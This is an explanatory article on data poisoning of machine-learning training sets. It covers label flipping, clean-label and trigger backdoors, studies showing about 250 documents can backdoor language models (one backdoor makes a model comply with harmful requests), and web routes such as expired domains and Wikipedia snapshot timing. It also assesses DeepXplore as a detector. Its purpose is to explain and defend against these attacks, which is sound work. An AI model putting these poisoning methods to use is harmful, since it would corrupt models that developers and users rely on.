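# Data pollution attacks on training sets and whether generated test inputs can detect them

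## What is training data pollution?

Training data pollution is deliberate tampering with the examples a machine-learning model learns from, in order to change what the trained model does. Most of the literature calls it data poisoning. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "pollution". It presents a tool that generates test inputs for neural networks, and one of its experiments tries the tool on a set of training images with false labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers misled a program that writes signatures for recognising computer worms.

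### How a model learns from labelled examples

A polluted sample is a training example that an attacker has added, altered or mislabelled. Pei and colleagues created such samples in a copy of the training set of MNIST, a standard public collection of handwritten digits. The set holds 60,000 small grey images, each labelled with the digit it is supposed to show. Pei and colleagues changed the label to 1 on 30% of the images labelled 9. About one MNIST image in ten is a 9, so the polluted copy contains roughly 1,800 false labels, about 3% of the whole.

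The model that learns from these images is a neural network: layers of simple computing units (neurons), with a number called a weight on every connection between them. An image enters as a list of pixel values, and ten numbers come out at the other end, one for each digit, which can be read as probabilities. At first the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training improves it by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. A common choice is

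loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled digit. If a 9 has the label 9 and the network gives that answer 99%, the loss is 0.01. If the network gives it only 1%, the loss is 4.6. The training algorithm averages the loss over the whole set, works out how a small change in each weight would move that average, changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

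A polluted sample might be an image of a 9 labeled 1. A network that correctly reads the image as a 9 might give the label 1 a probability of 0.5%, for a loss of 5.3. The loss formula does not distinguish false labels from true ones, and the algorithm can reduce this loss only by shifting the weights until the network gives this image, and often others like it, a higher probability of being a 1.

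An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. A trained network divides that space into regions, one for each digit. The surface between the regions for 9s and 1s is a decision boundary, and polluted samples work by moving it.

The intermediate layers between the pixels and the answer matter a good deal for detection. Pei and colleagues describe a network that tells faces from cars. Its first layers pick up edges and colours, and its last few combine them into noses, eyes, wheels and headlights. In a digit reader, the early layers would pick up strokes and the later ones loops and stems. The numbers an intermediate layer outputs for an image are the network's internal representation of that image. Two 9s in different handwriting may share few pixels and still lie close together in this representation, because the network treats them alike. A 9 labelled 1 may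 well lie nearer to the other 9s than to the genuine 1s, and an auditor can look for that.

### Pollution and its neighbours

Ordinary datasets also contain wrong labels, known as label noise, because annotators make mistakes, instructions are ambiguous, and automatic labelling tools make errors. A single 9 labelled 1 looks the same whether an annotator or an attacker put it there, so a false label is worth correcting but doesn't prove an attack. An attacker, however, acts deliberately and can choose which samples to alter, concentrate them where they do the most damage, and shape them to get past a known check. A pattern of errors is therefore better evidence. Careless annotators would spread their mistakes over many pairs of digits, so 1,800 nines labelled 1 with hardly any other errors would be hard to blame on carelessness, though a bug in a labelling script could cause it.

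An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a finished model gets it wrong. The training data and the weights stay the same. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of attacks by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from attacks with adversarial examples, which happen afterwards. This makes it difficult to detect pollution with generated test inputs, which an algorithm makes to expose a fault in a model. The mathematics for producing them is much the same as for producing adversarial examples. Networks trained on clean data have adversarial examples too, so an input that fools a model is not, by itself, a sign that anyone tampered with its training data.

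Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive the developer's instructions and outside material as a single stream of text. An attacker can therefore place their own instructions in the outside material. This attack also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The same web page could be used for either prompt injection or pollution. It is prompt injection if an assistant opens the page while answering a question and follows a hidden instruction there, and pollution if a developer collects the page for a training set and the next model behaves differently because of it.

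An attacker with access to the model itself may not need to alter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues use the term model poisoning for direct changes to a model's parameters. These changes can cause the same hidden misbehaviour but leave nothing in the training set for an auditor to find.

### What attackers want

Surveys of the field agree that these attacks have three aims. The oldest is a general loss of accuracy, which the literature calls an availability or indiscriminate attack. An attacker who wants to make a digit reader useless would pollute examples of every digit, so that the finished model misreads all sorts of ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 case in which researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks usually show up in routine accuracy tests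 because they are meant to cause a large drop in accuracy.

A targeted attack aims to make the model err on one chosen input or a handful of them. For example, an attacker might want the model to read one particular handwritten 9 on a form as a 1. The model still reads every other digit correctly, so its overall accuracy hardly changes, and a test set will reveal the fault only if it happens to include that image or one very like it. Some attacks target a whole group of similar inputs. The polluted copy of MNIST is closest to this variant, since its false labels all push the model towards the same wrong answer for one class, the 9s.

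The remaining aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose some training images have a small white square in one corner, and all of them are labelled 1, whatever digit they show. A network can learn that the square means 1. It then classifies ordinary digits correctly but labels a 7 with a white square as a 1. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature requires both.

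*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates these aims as changes to a boundary between stop signs and speed limit signs. An indiscriminate attack rotates the whole boundary, so many signs end up on the wrong side. A targeted attack leaves most of the boundary alone but bends it around one particular stop sign. A backdoor attack keeps clean signs correctly separated, but any stop sign that bears the trigger is classified as a speed limit sign. Accuracy tests sample ordinary inputs, so a polluted model can pass one if the attacker has moved the boundary only where such inputs don't lie.

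Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list three. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. In the third case, somebody submitted a batch of near-identical ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which let outsiders influence their training.

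### How they alter the data

The same aim can be pursued by different means, and the means decides what an inspection of the data could turn up.

Label flipping changes the labels of inputs but not the inputs themselves, as with the 9s labeled 1. A person who saw one of those images next to its label would notice the mistake at once, but finding the mistakes this way would require looking through 60,000 images.

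In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, so checking for wrong labels does not expose them. This suits an attacker who cannot set the labels or expects somebody to check them. The attacker submits images that any human checker would accept as a 1, with the correct label 1, but with faint changes to the pixels. In one version, the changes give these images almost the same internal representation as the attacker's chosen 9, and the network comes to associate that 9 with the answer 1. Vassilev and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would lack control of the labels, because in malware detection, for instance, anyone can submit a file while antivirus tools assign the label. They add that most research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels, since an attacker who controls the labels has an easy job anyway.

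The attacker may also add samples. Someone who cannot change the existing MNIST images might still be able to contribute new ones to a collection that accepts them, such as 7s with a white square and the label 1. The emails to Gmail were additions of this sort. Zhao and colleagues group wholly fabricated samples with those whose input and label have both changed, and place most backdoor attacks in that category. Adding samples can overlap with the other methods, because a new sample may have a false label or a plausible one.

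### What an auditor may hold

Whether anyone can find pollution depends heavily on what they have access to. Cinà and colleagues classify defences by whether the defender has access to the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. For audits after training, the list should also include auditors who can only send inputs and read the answers, and auditors who have a second model for comparison.

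| What the auditor holds | Questions that become answerable |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which samples look out of place? Which labels do not fit their inputs? |
| Model weights | How does the network represent this image internally? Is there a small pattern that turns almost any digit into a 1? |
| Query access only | What answer does the model give to this input? |
| Verified clean examples | How accurate is the model on data that nobody has tampered with? What do ordinary inputs look like? |
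| Reference model | On which inputs do the two models disagree? |

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the answer and use this to search for an input that exposes a fault. With only query access, the auditor has to try inputs and observe the outputs, which generally takes many more attempts. Neither kind of access is enough to identify a polluted sample. A good test input can show that the model misreads certain 9s, but the auditor needs the training set to find out which images caused this.

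Clean examples are useful mostly for measuring normal accuracy and for testing a suspected trigger on ordinary images. But they have to come from a source the attacker could not reach, and for a large task somebody has to verify them by hand.

A reference model is one that the auditor believes to be free of the suspected pollution. Comparing it with the suspect model is a form of differential testing, which means giving the same input to two or more systems built for the same task and treating disagreement as a sign of error. The auditor does not need to know the right answer in advance. Pei and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this method. Networks also disagree for reasons unrelated to pollution, such as different architectures or training settings, and the method cannot detect a mistake that all the models make.

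People checking a model for pollution differ widely in what they have access to. A company that collected its own data and trained its own model has the data and the weights, and it can retrain without the suspect samples to see whether the error goes away. A company that downloaded a model from the internet has the weights but often not the data. A customer who pays to use a model over a network usually has only query access and any clean examples they can collect. Pei and colleagues had unusually good access in their experiment, with the training set and both a clean and a polluted network.

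### Measuring a detector

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 30 of them polluted, and a detector flags 60 images as suspicious. On inspection, 27 of the 60 are polluted and 33 are clean.

- Recall is the share of polluted samples that the detector flags: 27 of 30, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that are polluted: 27 of 60, or 45%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the detector flags by mistake: 33 of 970, or about 3.4%.

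Pei and colleagues report a recall of 95.6% for their experiment, but recall alone is a poor measure of a detector. A detector that flagged all 1,000 images would have a recall of 100% but would be useless, because its precision would be 3% and its false positive rate 100%.

Precision also depends on how rare pollution is. If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and q the polluted share of the data, then

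precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q)).

If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, is run on one million samples of which 250 are polluted, it finds 225 of them but also flags about 34,000 clean samples, so only about one flag in 150 is correct. A false positive rate that seems harmless in a small experiment can therefore make the polluted samples in a large dataset hard to find among the false alarms. The same measures apply to methods that judge a whole model instead of single samples. Recall is then the share of polluted models that the method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.

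## How does polluted data harm a model, and how little is enough?

### Flipped labels and the decision boundary

A classifier tends to give the most common label among similar training images, and false labels do harm by changing which label is most common. In the polluted copy of MNIST, 30% of the 9s are labelled 1. A simple, idealised calculation gives a rough idea of how far this should move the decision boundary, though it is not one of Pei and colleagues' published results.

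Some handwritten 9s and 1s have a loop so narrow that a reader could take them for either digit. In a group of such images that all look alike, let p9 be the share the writers meant as 9s and p1 = 1 − p9 the share they meant as 1s. An ideal classifier learns these shares and predicts the more common digit, so on clean data it predicts 9 whenever p9 is above 50%.

Now flip the labels of 30% of all 9s, chosen at random. Within the group, the share labelled 9 falls to 0.7·p9 and the share labelled 1 rises to p1 + 0.3·p9. The classifier answers 1 when

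p1 + 0.3·p9 > 0.7·p9.

Substituting 1 − p9 for p1 gives 1 > 1.4·p9, so the classifier answers 1 whenever p9 is below 1/1.4, or about 71%. An image that is 65% likely to be a 9 is now classified as a 1 instead of a 9. An image that is 99% likely to be a 9 is still classified as a 9, because 69% of the images like it still have the right label, but the classifier's confidence drops from 99% to 69%. For any flipped share f below one half, the threshold is 1/(2(1 − f)).

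| Share of 9s relabelled as 1 | An image comes out as a 9 only if p9 is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | no image comes out as a 9 |

Most MNIST digits are easy to read, so few 9s should be so ambiguous that their probability of being a 9 is only 50% to 71%. An ideal classifier would therefore lose little accuracy even if nearly a third of its training 9s were mislabelled, but it would misclassify every 9 if more than half were.

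Flipping labels from 9 to 1 can also make the classifier confuse 9s with the other eight digits. Suppose an image is 55% likely to be a 9 and 45% likely to be a 4. After the flipping, the support is 38.5% for 9, 45% for 4 and 16.5% for 1, so the classifier predicts 4. Some 9s are now misclassified as 4s even though no labels on 4s were changed, and an auditor who looked only for confusion between 9s and 1s would miss these errors.

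Real networks can depart from this ideal because they can memorise. A large network has enough weights to fit individual training images, so after long training it may answer 1 for each mislabelled 9 while still reading most of the surrounding 9s correctly. The region for 9s then contains small pockets of 1, each around a polluted sample. The network reads any new 9 that lands in a pocket as a 1, so even clearly written 9s can fail when the flipped share is far below one half. Memorising also makes the polluted samples harder to find, because their loss drops to almost nothing and no longer stands out from the rest. The extent of memorising depends on the size of the network and the length of training.

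The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks 9s at random, which wastes most of the false labels because the effect depends on the share of similar images that are mislabelled. An attacker who put the same 1,800 false labels on 9s that slant to the left could mislabel nearly all the left-slanting 9s and none of the others. According to earlier research cited in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), large networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen noise can cause a targeted mistake.

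### Backdoors and clean-label samples

A backdoor is the extreme case of this concentration. Almost no clean training image has a white square in the corner, so nearly all the images that have one are the attacker's, and these are labelled 1. The attacker needs to outnumber the clean data only among images with the square.

This also explains why the model stays accurate on ordinary digits. Training takes small steps towards a lower average loss, which favours giving the square a strong influence on the answer. That lowers the loss on the polluted images without raising it on the clean ones, which have no square. Changing how the network responds to strokes and loops could also lower the loss on the polluted images, but it would raise the loss on tens of thousands of clean digits. A test set of ordinary digits has no squares either, so it never triggers the square's influence.

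In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. On eight standard tests, the backdoored model's accuracy differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point, and on several it was slightly higher.

Clean-label samples can produce similarly one-sided evidence without a wrong label. The last layer of a digit reader separates the classes using the network's internal representation of each image rather than its pixels. An attacker can therefore alter some 1s faintly so that their representations lie next to that of a chosen 9. These images are correctly labeled 1 but lie deep in the region for 9s, so their loss is high. Training lowers the loss by extending the region for 1s to include them, and the chosen 9 is then classified as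 a 1 too because it lies among them. That 9 never has to appear in the training set. The method's weakness is that the attacker usually has to guess the representation from another network, and the representation in the victim's network keeps shifting during training.

### The 250-document study

Language models learn from the same kind of loss. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the label at each point is the next token in the text. Training on a polluted document therefore teaches the model a false continuation. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web.

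Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which few outsiders could place. Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double their standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 polluted documents into each training set at random positions. Three runs of every combination produced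 72 models.

Each polluted document consisted of ordinary text, a short trigger, and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor tended to produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

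The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. With 500, the curves for the different models almost coincided. The last column of the table gives approximate readings from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
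| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the least affected, even though its training data had the highest percentage of polluted documents, so the percentage did not decide the outcome. Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor appeared after the model had seen about the same number of polluted documents in each run, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

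One proposed explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The white square example also suggests that a rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so more clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts the backdoor.

In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took Pythia-6.9B from halfway through its original training and continued training it with polluted samples that showed this switch. They varied the polluted share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of polluted samples. However, the model needed more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of samples that the algorithm processes before each change to the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number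 of separate weight changes to form.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining, gave similar results. The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 polluted samples to pass 80% success, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases, although they warn that a slightly different fitting method could produce a different formula. Training settings mattered more. In one series with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed rose from 20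 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the weights.

The study included no pretraining runs with between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the minimum needed for the gibberish backdoor is unknown. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. The backdoors in the pretraining runs triggered only simple behavior, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety training.

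Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their limited evidence suggests it might not. When they fine-tuned the polluted Pythia model on German questions with English answers, the German backdoor almost disappeared. But that fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor could hardly target it so precisely.

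### Does the number matter, or the share?

Several papers from 2026 disagree on whether the result holds elsewhere. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack whose polluted samples make a fine-tuned model reveal other people's training text. The attack worked about equally well with 100 such samples in sets of 2,500 and 10,000. The rate of near-verbatim copying stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one model and close to 6% in another. This fits the idea that an attack needs a constant number of polluted samples, regardless of the size of the training set.

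*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite. Its attack makes a model bring up a chosen subject. In fine-tuning runs on Google's Gemma 3, a set with 2,000 polluted and 3,000 clean samples had the same effect as one with 4,000 polluted and 6,000 clean, both 40% polluted. The results may differ because of the kind of behaviour being taught. Every clean answer that leaves the subject out trains the model against a general tendency to mention it, but clean samples that lack a rare trigger don't train the model against responding to that trigger.

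Dilution can eventually matter even for a narrow behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies a planted habit of answering "Michael" in German. With batches of 128, 500 polluted samples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to plant it in Qwen3-8B, but 400 were not. The effect of 500 polluted samples weakened as added clean data brought the expected number per batch below one. Oddly, 5,000 polluted samples without any clean data also had no effect. With batches of 64 or fewer, the attack failed completely, yet Souly and colleagues used a batch size of one for GPT-3.5 Turbo and succeeded with fewer than 100 polluted samples. A theoretical paper, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), finds that a model's sensitivity also changes with its size and with how far training has progressed. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a measurement of one simple backdoor under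 particular settings, and it may not apply to other attacks.

False information can harm a model without a trigger. In January 2025 *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. According to ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks*, the resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors, although they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. One token in 100,000 is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Because all of the misinformation concerned medicine, it must have made up a much larger share of the text on the affected topics.

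In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as the carmaker Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a sentence favouring Citroen a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data, which is close to chance. The figure rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were polluted, and to 71.2% at 0.01%. Increasing the polluted share to 0.1% added almost nothing.

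Most of this preference disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. The polluted versions of the largest model then scored between 53.6% and 54.6%, compared with 51.3% for the clean version. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that later training doesn't always reduce the harm. The paper studies models that write commands for a computer to run, with a triggered backdoor planted by polluting 0.1% of the pretraining data. In one test of the model with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked in 1.1% of attempts after pretraining, 16.2% after the first round of fine-tuning and 12.5% after the last. These figures are very uncertain (the interval for the last is 1.9% to 22.4%), but a model trained in the same way on clean data never produced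 the attacker's output. Perhaps a model has to become competent at such tasks before a backdoor in them can take effect. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests a model only after pretraining could find almost nothing and still release a compromised assistant.

### How outsiders reach web-scale training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the polluted samples into the training set themselves. An outsider has to get them included, and Anthropic argues that this is the harder part, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could add more polluted text by making the page longer.

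Maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns a website can later change the picture behind an address. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that some domains on these lists had expired, so anybody could buy them. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of entries. They bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have polluted.

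They also tested whether so little control would be enough for an attack. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a local copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the target image in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to get a harmless image classed as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

An attacker could also have polluted training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that made them copied articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot after volunteers had corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method could have put false edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits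 on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the image datasets began to include cryptographic hashes, which let downloaders check that a file hasn't changed. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also don't help if the attacker's text is already on a page when it is collected, as is normally the case with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers get much of their training text.

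Graf and colleagues examined public comment sections as a way to get text onto other people's pages. About 3.4% of the pages in their sample of Common Crawl had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. They multiplied these estimates to get a success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 polluted pages in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000. Advertisements did not work because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

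Graf and colleagues did all of this on stored pages and test sites. Their estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do, since they did not test websites' protection against automated comments. The comparison with the 250-document study is loose because the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments could plant a backdoor.

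### Pollution observed outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to attack two of the image datasets. They found one domain with changed pictures and a new owner, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

Open campaigns to spoil training data began later. Artists use Nightshade, a program that alters images almost invisibly so that models learn the wrong thing from them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which fewer than 100 such images corrupted how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responded to a particular prompt. Later research found that the protection weakens if a developer adapts the training or merely rescales the images. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release, which shows its popularity but doesn't establish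 that it harmed a commercial model.

The campaigns of 2026 also target text and code. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes them as both a protest and a security concern, and reports no measured damage to either product. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how far the material has spread, having followed the output of three tools. Poison Fountain generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can pass it to the programs that collect training data. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap those programs in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Human annotators found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68% of a sample of 322 Poison Fountain documents. A standard set of filters for training code nevertheless accepted 93.6% of the tool's code, nearly the same share as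 for real code.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Their research questions cover whether the material gets into the data, but not how it affects a model.

The 250 documents that created a backdoor in the laboratory study all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, so the 250-document threshold doesn't apply to the 564 documents. Its errors are closer to random noise, which large networks tolerate well. The tool could still do harm if enough of its output got through, but nobody has shown how much that would take.

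The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a political example of data pollution. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network.

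These citations do not establish that the network polluted any training data, because a chatbot with web search can open a page and cite it without any change to its weights. To show an effect of training, researchers would have to find the same claims in the model's answers with search switched off. They would then have to rule out other sources for the claims, ideally by comparing the model with one trained without the network's pages. Outsiders can test the answers with search off for some commercial models, but the comparison requires the training data and enough computing power to train again, which in practice only the developers have.

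## How did DeepXplore use generated inputs to find mislabelled training images?

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to find mistakes in neural networks without labelling test data by hand. The tool starts from an ordinary input on which several networks agree and changes it until one of them gives a different answer. In one example, a driving network correctly steers left when given a photograph of a bend, but steers right, into the guardrail, when the photograph is slightly darker. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on five datasets, which held handwritten digits, everyday photographs, driving footage, PDF files and Android apps. On a laptop, the tool produced an average of one error-exposing input per second.

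Finding polluted training data was a secondary use of DeepXplore, and the paper describes that experiment in one paragraph. The value of the result depends on how DeepXplore generates its inputs.

### The search for a disagreement

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task, access to their weights, and unlabelled real inputs, called seeds.

1. Take a seed, such as an image of a 9, that all the networks put in the same class. Call this class c.
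2. Pick one network at random. The aim is to change this network's answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Pick a neuron that no earlier test input has activated.
4. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect a score, called the objective, that combines these aims.
5. Restrict the change so that the image stays realistic, then alter the pixels a little in the direction that raises the objective.
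6. Run all the networks on the new image. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the image as a test input and move on to the next seed. If not, go back to step 3.

The run ends when the saved inputs have activated as large a share of the neurons as the user asked for. The objective is

objective = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ1·F_j(x)[c] + λ2·f_n(x).

Here x is the image, F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and j is the chosen network. The sum covers every network except j, so it is high when the others remain confident in the original class. The next term is subtracted, so the objective rises as the chosen network loses confidence in that class. f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The user sets λ1 and λ2 to decide how much weight each aim gets.

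DeepXplore raises the objective by gradient ascent. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how fast the objective would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. DeepXplore uses much the same mathematics as training, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Suppose there are only two networks, one clean and one polluted, and the seed is a 9. If the polluted network is chosen, the first two parts equal the clean network's confidence in 9 minus λ1 times the polluted network's. The search succeeds when it reaches an image between the two decision boundaries. In the previous section's idealised calculation, with 30% of the 9s relabelled as 1, these are the images that are between 50% and 71% likely to be a 9.

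The same calculation suggests that λ1 has to be fairly large. If the clean classifier's confidence in 9 is p9, the ideal polluted classifier's is 0.7·p9, and the first two parts add up to p9·(1 − 0.7·λ1). With λ1 = 1 this is 0.3·p9, which is highest for the clearest 9s, so the search would move away from the images it is supposed to find. It would move towards them only if λ1 were above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Real networks are not related this simply, but Pei and colleagues also found that a larger λ1 helped on MNIST, where they compared clean networks with each other. Finding the first disagreement took 0.28 seconds on average at λ1 = 0.5 and 0.17 seconds at λ1 = 3.

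A disagreement between networks does not show which one is wrong. When Pei and colleagues added generated inputs to a training set to improve a network's accuracy, they used the majority's answer as the label. The pollution experiment has only two networks, which can't form a majority, so it works only because the experimenters know which one to trust. *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, an early commentary from Foretellix, which makes testing software for automated vehicles, warned that an inconsistency could be a fault in one's own network or an omission in somebody else's, so a person would have to go through every inconsistency.

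### Neuron coverage and its critics

The inactive neuron is part of the objective because a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same fault in different forms. Pei and colleagues wanted their inputs to exercise as much of each network as possible, and they needed a way to measure this. Programmers use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, but it is of little use for a neural network because every image goes through the same lines of code. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for each network but never activated more than 34% of its neurons.

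Pei and colleagues therefore introduced neuron coverage. A neuron counts as activated if its output is above a chosen threshold, and

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input / all neurons.

The coverage formula printed in the paper has "for all" in place of "at least one", so taken literally it counts only the neurons that every test input activates. Pei and colleagues used a 268-neuron version of LeNet-5, a small digit reader that is also used in the pollution experiment. They found that two images of different digits activate about 84 neurons each, with 46 in common. Together the two images activate about 121 neurons, for a coverage of 45%. The printed formula would give 17%, and adding more test inputs could lower that figure but not raise it.

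The "for all" in the formula for neuron coverage is evidently a mistake. When Pei and colleagues report their measurements, they describe a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the measure in the same way. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) repeated the mistake when they reproduced the formula in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

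Pei and colleagues defended neuron coverage by comparing pairs of images. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for images of different digits, which suggests that different neurons respond to different features. This is a reasonable basis for using coverage to describe how varied a test set is, but it doesn't establish that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

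Harel-Canada and colleagues tested how neuron coverage correlates with the share of test images that fool a network, how natural the images look, and how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They hypothesised a strong positive correlation, of 0.7 or more, but found one in only 2 of 64 results for fooling the network, 1 of 64 for naturalness and 3 of 64 for the spread of answers.

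Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage makes a test set worse, but their results are better evidence that coverage is a poor guide to faults than that raising it does harm. The correlation between coverage and fooling the network was negative in 33 of the 64 results and positive in about 23, and most were weak. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on the added term increased, but heavy weight on almost any second goal could have that effect because it diverts the search from the first. They also say that they do not consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of a search.

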